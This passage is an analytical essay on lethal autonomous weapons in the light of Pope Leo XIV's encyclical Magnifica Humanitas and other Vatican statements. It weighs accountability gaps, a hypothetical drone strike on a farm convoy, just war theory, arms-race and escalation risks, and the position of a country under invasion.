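Much of the difficulty comes from treating the robot as a soldier. If it is a weapon, the commander is responsible for the attack itself, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges whoever plans or decides on an attack to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies similarly to Sparrow that responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does can be assigned through the military chain of command.

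The commander's state of mind is a harder problem. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. That court may therefore be unable to convict an officer who recklessly releases an unreliable drone. States could change this by making reckless deployment a crime.

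Human Rights Watch also asks whether one robot's mistake would put a commander on notice about every other robot of the same model. It surely should if they run the same software in similar conditions. In this respect a fleet of robots is easier to judge than a platoon, because an officer can infer little about his other soldiers from one soldier's crime.

Holding the state responsible is simpler, as Human Rights Watch concedes, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for the harm its forces had done there. But the order came 23 years after Congo first brought the case, and bereaved families cannot bring cases to that court themselves. They would do little better in American courts, where the military is immune from claims over combat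 and acts abroad, and contractors are immune if they built the weapon to the government's specifications.

Strict liability would make a state pay without anyone having to prove fault. A 1972 treaty on space objects set a precedent by making the launching state pay for any damage they do on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should also be liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons, even when nobody has committed a crime. Human Rights Watch rejects no-fault compensation as a substitute for accountability because it neither condemns nor punishes anyone. That is true, but strict liability would still considerably weaken Tomasi's last step, because a government that must pay for every mistake gains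 much less from having an excuse.

The accountability gap is also older than autonomous weapons. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker's car for one carrying a bomb. Humans watched the car for hours and decided to fire, yet the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The case supports the view that the fault lies largely in the law and in how states apply it, but it also gives some reason to doubt that states will fix the problem.

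### The encyclical's remedies and a farm convoy

Leo also treats the gap as something rules can narrow. In paragraphs 199 and 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he asks for a chain of responsibility that others can identify and verify. PPC Land reports that this chain includes those who design and train the system. He also wants people to have time for judgement, civilians to be protected, and investigators to be able to reconstruct a decision afterwards. The demand that decisions can be reconstructed fits his objection to "opaque or automated processes", which Human Rights Watch quotes.

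In the October address Leo XIV also called for independent supervision and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. In the Italian text he also asks for *controllo umano*, which can mean either human control or human oversight. The word "oversight" in English reports of the speech therefore probably does not mean he had softened his position since May.

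To see what these remedies would change, suppose an army sends a drone to destroy towed artillery in a farming district at harvest time. It may search for four hours. At dusk it finds three tractors pulling covered trailers and classifies them as guns. An operator has ten seconds to call off the attack but does not, and the drone kills six farm workers.

| Person | Deserves blame if | Possible excuse |
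|---|---|---|
| Designer | Tests showed frequent errors in low light and he kept quiet | The manual gave the error rate |
| Trainer | She used few pictures of farm vehicles, knowing where the drone would fly | The army never told her where it would fly |
| Commander | He ignored the manual or the harvest, or allowed too long a search | Nobody had passed the error rate on to him |
| Operator | He saw that the trailers were not guns and did nothing | He had ten seconds and a blurred picture |

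All four excuses could be true at once. The designer may have put the error rate in the manual, and a procurement official may have left the manual in a drawer. That official would then deserve much of the blame, but people might overlook him if there were no record of who received the manual.

The encyclical's chain of responsibility would require a named officer to confirm before the flight that he knew the error rate and had approved the area and the hours, so he could not plead ignorance later. The requirement of time for judgement would rule out the ten-second window, so the army would have to give the operator longer or keep the drone away from farmland. If the drone had stored its images and its software version, investigators could run the same images through the same program to see whether it repeated the mistake. They can't do that with a soldier's memory, although they might still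 struggle to explain why the program mistook a trailer for a gun.

Even if all these people had taken proper care, the drone might still have hit the tractors. Nobody would then deserve punishment, and the families could expect only an explanation and compensation. The same is true when a careful gunner makes an honest mistake. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in any war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Whether a drone is such a weapon depends a good deal on how an army designs and uses it, so the accountability argument supports strict conditions on autonomous weapons better than it supports a total ban.

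These conditions also depend on who can see the records. An army that wanted to avoid blame could store every image and then classify the files, leaving the farm workers' families with no answers. Leo's request for independent supervision may therefore matter more than any rule about what a drone must record.

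## Just war, easier wars and the arms race

The Holy See expects autonomous weapons to lead to more killing, and impunity is only one reason. Its diplomats also argue that leaders will go to war more readily when robots do the fighting, and that rivals will race to copy each other's machines. The argument relies on just war theory, which Catholics have long used to judge when a country may fight. In May 2026 Leo XIV wrote that the theory was "outdated", and Catholics have argued since about what he meant.

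### When a country may fight

The just war tradition goes back to Augustine in the fifth century. In the thirteenth, Aquinas asked for a ruler with the authority to declare war, a just cause and a right intention. Paragraph 2309 of the Catechism is stricter. It sets four conditions for military defence, and Angelus News pointed out when it reported on the encyclical that a country must meet them all at the same time:

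- The damage the aggressor does must be lasting, grave and certain.
- All other ways of stopping it must have proved impractical or ineffective.
- The defence must have serious prospects of success.
- Fighting must not cause worse evils than it removes. The power of modern weapons weighs heavily here.

The Vatican's objection to LAWS mainly concerns the second condition, usually called last resort. *Antiqua et Nova* grants that AI could help nations "seek peace and ensure security", as quoted in Aleteia's *AI weapons should never be used in war says Vatican* (2026). But it also says, in paragraph 99, that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage and so work against the principle of last resort. Leo likewise wrote in paragraph 197 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (excerpted by CCJR, a council of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, 2026) that the growing ease of deploying such weapons makes war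 more "feasible", and that this "violates the principle" that armed force is a last resort.

It is too strong to say that autonomous weapons violate the principle of last resort. An easy war can still be a last resort, and many governments have rushed into hard ones. The doctrinal note's more cautious wording is easier to defend. It amounts to a prediction that leaders who own these weapons will be tempted to give up on diplomacy sooner.

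AI also makes the first condition harder to meet. In a passage that the USCCB quotes, Leo wrote that AI transforms "defense into threat prediction", and predictions are rarely certain. Suppose a warning system recognises 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. If the rival attacks on one day in 10,000, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. A government that struck first at every alarm would nearly always hit a country that wasn't attacking it. In a footnote to paragraph 192, Leo warned against stretching self-defence to cover "preventive" attacks of this kind.

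By contrast, robots may help meet the third condition by giving a small country a serious prospect of success against an invader it would otherwise have to let in.

### Would leaders start more wars?

Tomasi explained the mechanism in his May 2014 speech, which the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2021) has republished in full. If one side suffers "no casualties or tales of horror", its leaders face milder political consequences at home for waging war, and so have less reason to avoid hasty military action. A year later his mission added that autonomous weapons are also fairly cheap to produce. Monsignor Daniel Pacho, speaking for the Holy See in February 2026, gave a more psychological reason. He said that when weapons become the combatants, the burden of responsibility disappears, "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict" (Altieri, 2026, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons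 development*).

None of these arguments depends on theology. Silverman reports that Guterres and Spoljaric, in their August appeal for a treaty, also objected to weapons that "make it easier to wage war".

Decent evidence supports the first half of Tomasi's argument. The political scientist John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. If that pattern holds, the first thousand casualties reduce support far more than the fiftieth thousand, and a war with almost none would lose little support. But Mueller measured support for wars that had already begun.

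Libya is closer to what Tomasi feared. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign there past the 60 days that American law allows without congressional approval. It argued that the law did not apply, partly because American forces faced so little risk of casualties. Many of the aircraft had pilots, so the case is stronger evidence about how low risk affects a political check than about robots. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested the effect of drones more directly, using survey experiments, and found real but uneven effects on Americans' support for using force.

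The prospect of losing soldiers also seems to deter some governments much more than others. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with well over 100,000 soldiers and has kept fighting despite enormous losses. A ruler who can ignore grieving families can go to war without replacing soldiers with robots.

A lower threshold for going to war isn't always bad. After eighteen American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, the US government was reluctant to intervene in Africa again, and it stayed out of Rwanda the following spring while militias and soldiers killed around 800,000 people. Robots might have made a rescue politically possible. Tomasi assumes that leaders fight too many wars and will use any new freedom to fight more bad ones. That is probably right on the whole, but nobody has shown that it holds for autonomous weapons.

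### Copying, inequality and escalation

Tomasi expected some states to justify these weapons by saying that someone else would build them anyway. He answered that the advantage would not last. Large states would develop autonomous weapons first, but others could copy them without much difficulty, as had happened with military inventions "from crossbows to drones". Everyone would then face the weapons, including the states that invented them.

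In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers made much the same argument. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race was "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear bombs, the weapons would need no rare materials, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories accepted that robots would save the lives of their owner's soldiers, but like Tomasi they worried that this would make battle more likely. Their case for a ban is in one way easier to accept than the Holy See's, because it doesn't depend on believing that it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose a target.

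Experience with drones largely supports the prediction about copying. In the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from small commercial drones. Russia now builds its own version of Iran's Shahed attack drone, and in 2025 the United States introduced one modelled on it. Tomasi had expected small states to copy large ones, but in this case Russia and the United States copied Iran. Most of these drones fly to coordinates that a person has entered, so they are not LAWS, but their makers could add autonomous targeting largely through software and better sensors.

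Accounts differ on whether an arms race in autonomous weapons has begun. Sankaet Pathak, whose company makes humanoid robots and who therefore has a commercial interest in the matter, says that a "humanoid-soldier arms race is already happening", as quoted in ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*. The two robots his company sent to Ukraine in February 2026 were for testing in logistics and reconnaissance. In September 2025, the Holy See pointed to a broader development, the integration of AI into missile defence and equipment in space.

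In 2015 the Holy See also predicted that rich countries would gain most from autonomous weapons. They could easily violate the airspace of poorer countries, and existing divisions between states would deepen. An arms race would take money from health and education. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) likewise predicts that the harm will fall hardest on people least able to build such weapons or resist them.

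This prediction is in tension with the one about copying. If the weapons are cheap and easy to copy, poor states and militias will have them too, and rich states will lose some of their lead. Both predictions could be true at different times or of different weapons, since a small attack drone costs far less than an autonomous submarine. The claim about schools and hospitals is harder to test. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, but without them it might well have spent the money on other weapons.

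The newest of these warnings is in the November 2026 position paper, where the Holy See wrote that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, as quoted by Catholic Culture. Harmless versions of this have already happened. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used programs that set each price based on the other's, which drove the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million. In May 2010 automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down nearly 1,000 points within minutes, before an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, points out in *Army of None* (2018) that war has no referee to call such a pause.

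The military evidence is more limited. RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A single game with invented crises can show that such escalation is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely it is.

A crisis in 2019 suggests that unmanned weapons may sometimes reduce tension, although the Holy See warned in 2015 that small robots would cross borders more often in tense periods and provoke counter-attacks. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved a strike in return. He then called it off, saying that killing perhaps 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling it off would have been much harder for him if a pilot had died. But Trump had time to change his mind, and the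 Holy See's warning is about systems that would not give anyone that time.

### What did Leo call outdated?

In paragraph 192 Leo wrote that just war theory has "all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and is now outdated. He made an exception for self-defence "in the strictest sense". Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo declares ‘just war’ theory outdated in Vatican document* (2026) reported that he had "upended" a teaching in use since at least the fifth century.

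The change alarmed some Catholics. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* describes it as a step away from almost two millennia of church history and from the Augustinian tradition of Leo's own religious order. Others welcomed it as growth. Pearls and Irritations' *The Catholic Church removes ‘just’ from the theory of war* calls it "not a rupture but maturation", in line with papal teaching since John XXIII's 1963 peace encyclical.

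Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development, reads the sentence literally. After the encyclical's presentation he told reporters that "one cannot talk about just war", though he upheld the right to self-defence, according to *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church’s needle on slavery, just war*. In Sofia in November, he again said that Leo considers the theory superseded, InfoVaticana reports.

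A third group thinks that Leo rejected much less than the headlines suggest. Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher who studies the just war tradition, told katolsk.no (2026) that readers have to ask what the encyclical means by "war". The context helps somewhat, because Leo was complaining that states have revived war "as an instrument of international politics" (quoted in National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?*). A country that resists an invasion is not using war in that way. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* adds that Leo himself uses just war criteria to assess new military technology, and names Reichberg and the philosopher Edward Feser as sharing this view.

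This third reading fits the text best. Leo's footnote refers to the Catechism's "rigorous conditions" for legitimate defence, which the Catechism itself describes as the traditional elements of just war doctrine. Five paragraphs later he uses one of those conditions to condemn autonomous weapons. He seems to have kept the conditions but dropped the name "just war" so that no government can call its war just. In their 2015 paper on LAWS, the Holy See's diplomats had already noted that people had sometimes used the theory to justify immoral conflicts. Francis went nearly as far in 2020, writing that it was now very difficult to invoke the old criteria.

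The worry about misuse has some basis. The Jesuit magazine America notes that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson both invoked just war theory, without attending to its principles, in response to Leo's criticism of those who launch bombs. But bishops also use the theory to condemn wars. Earlier in 2026, Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington found that the American war against Iran failed the traditional criteria. Catholics could deny governments an excuse for war by abandoning the theory altogether, but bishops like McElroy would then lose a standard to hold governments to.

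The case against LAWS relies on only a small part of just war theory. The arguments from dignity, moral judgement and accountability do not depend on the theory, and a pacifist could accept all of them. The claim that LAWS make war too easy relies on the principle of last resort, which Leo kept. The Holy See's November position paper avoided the dispute over the theory entirely. As InfoVaticana observes, it argued from international humanitarian law and did not question armed defence.

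### A country under invasion

Bradley Strawser, one of the philosophers who argued that robots cannot act for the right reasons, also gave the best-known defence of sending machines in place of soldiers. In *Moral Predators* (2010) he argued that a commander with a justified mission must not expose soldiers to lethal danger unless doing so helps achieve something that safer means cannot. He thought it wrong for an officer to send a bomb-disposal technician when an available robot would work as well, and for an air force to risk pilots when drones could do the job.

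Tomasi called the wish to spare one's own forces "understandable and legitimate", but he also valued the deterrent that their deaths provide. In effect, he was asking soldiers to stay in danger partly so that their government would hesitate to go to war. That is hard to justify to a conscript whose country is defending itself in a war it did not choose.

Strawser's duty applies only if the safer means is not itself wrong. His 2010 argument concerned remotely piloted drones, and he did not extend it to fully autonomous weapons. The Holy See can therefore accept the duty and say that remote control satisfies it. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken a Russian position and prisoners using only drones and ground robots, and people were steering those machines.

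Russian jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and a drone. Ukrainian engineers have responded with software that keeps the drone on course for the last stretch to a target the pilot has already chosen. Because the pilot still chooses the target, this isn't a LAWS. The obvious next step is a drone that looks for another target when it has lost both its first one and its pilot. A Ukrainian commander who refuses to use such a drone may lose soldiers it would have saved. He is also fighting as a last resort by any reasonable standard, so the complaint that such weapons make war too feasible has little force against him.

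Deterrence strengthens the objection. A country that can fill its fields or coastal waters with cheap autonomous weapons may persuade a stronger neighbour not to invade. In 2024 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, described a plan to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China attacked. But the same machines could protect an invasion fleet, and no one knows yet whether autonomy helps attackers or defenders more.

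In paragraph 183, Leo conceded that AI can help protect civilians, and the prohibition the Holy See proposed in November does not cover every autonomous weapon. After the moratorium, the prohibition might allow Ukraine to use an autonomous interceptor that destroys incoming drones over open country, but it would still ban a drone that finds and attacks infantry, no matter how many Ukrainian lives that drone might save.

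A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Pope Leo's first AI encyclical* expected a blanket ban to eventually clash with the church's concern for relieving suffering. The reply was that Catholic teaching rarely gives up a principle for practical gain. That is true, and the tradition has always restrained defenders too. A defender may not shoot prisoners just because the invader does. But this answer works only if killing by machine is wrong in itself, as shooting prisoners is. The prediction that LAWS will cause more wars can't support it, since a country that gives them up while its enemy keeps them may not prevent any wars.

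A ban also restrains only those who obey it. In 1139 the church's Second Lateran Council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, yet a crossbow bolt killed Richard the Lionheart sixty years later. More recently, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia, which never joined it. Human Rights Watch counts 130 states that support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States are not among them.

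The arms-race argument explains why states might still want a treaty. Suppose each of two rivals would most like to be the only one with autonomous weapons. Its second choice is that neither has them, its third is that both do, and its last is that only the other does. Each will build the weapons whatever the other decides, so both will end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. A treaty can get them their second choice if each can check that the other is complying.

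Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an army could fly a drone by remote control one day and let the same drone choose its own targets the next, after a software update. The records of attacks that Leo wants armies to keep would not stop a state from cheating, but they might make cheating harder to deny if outsiders could see them.
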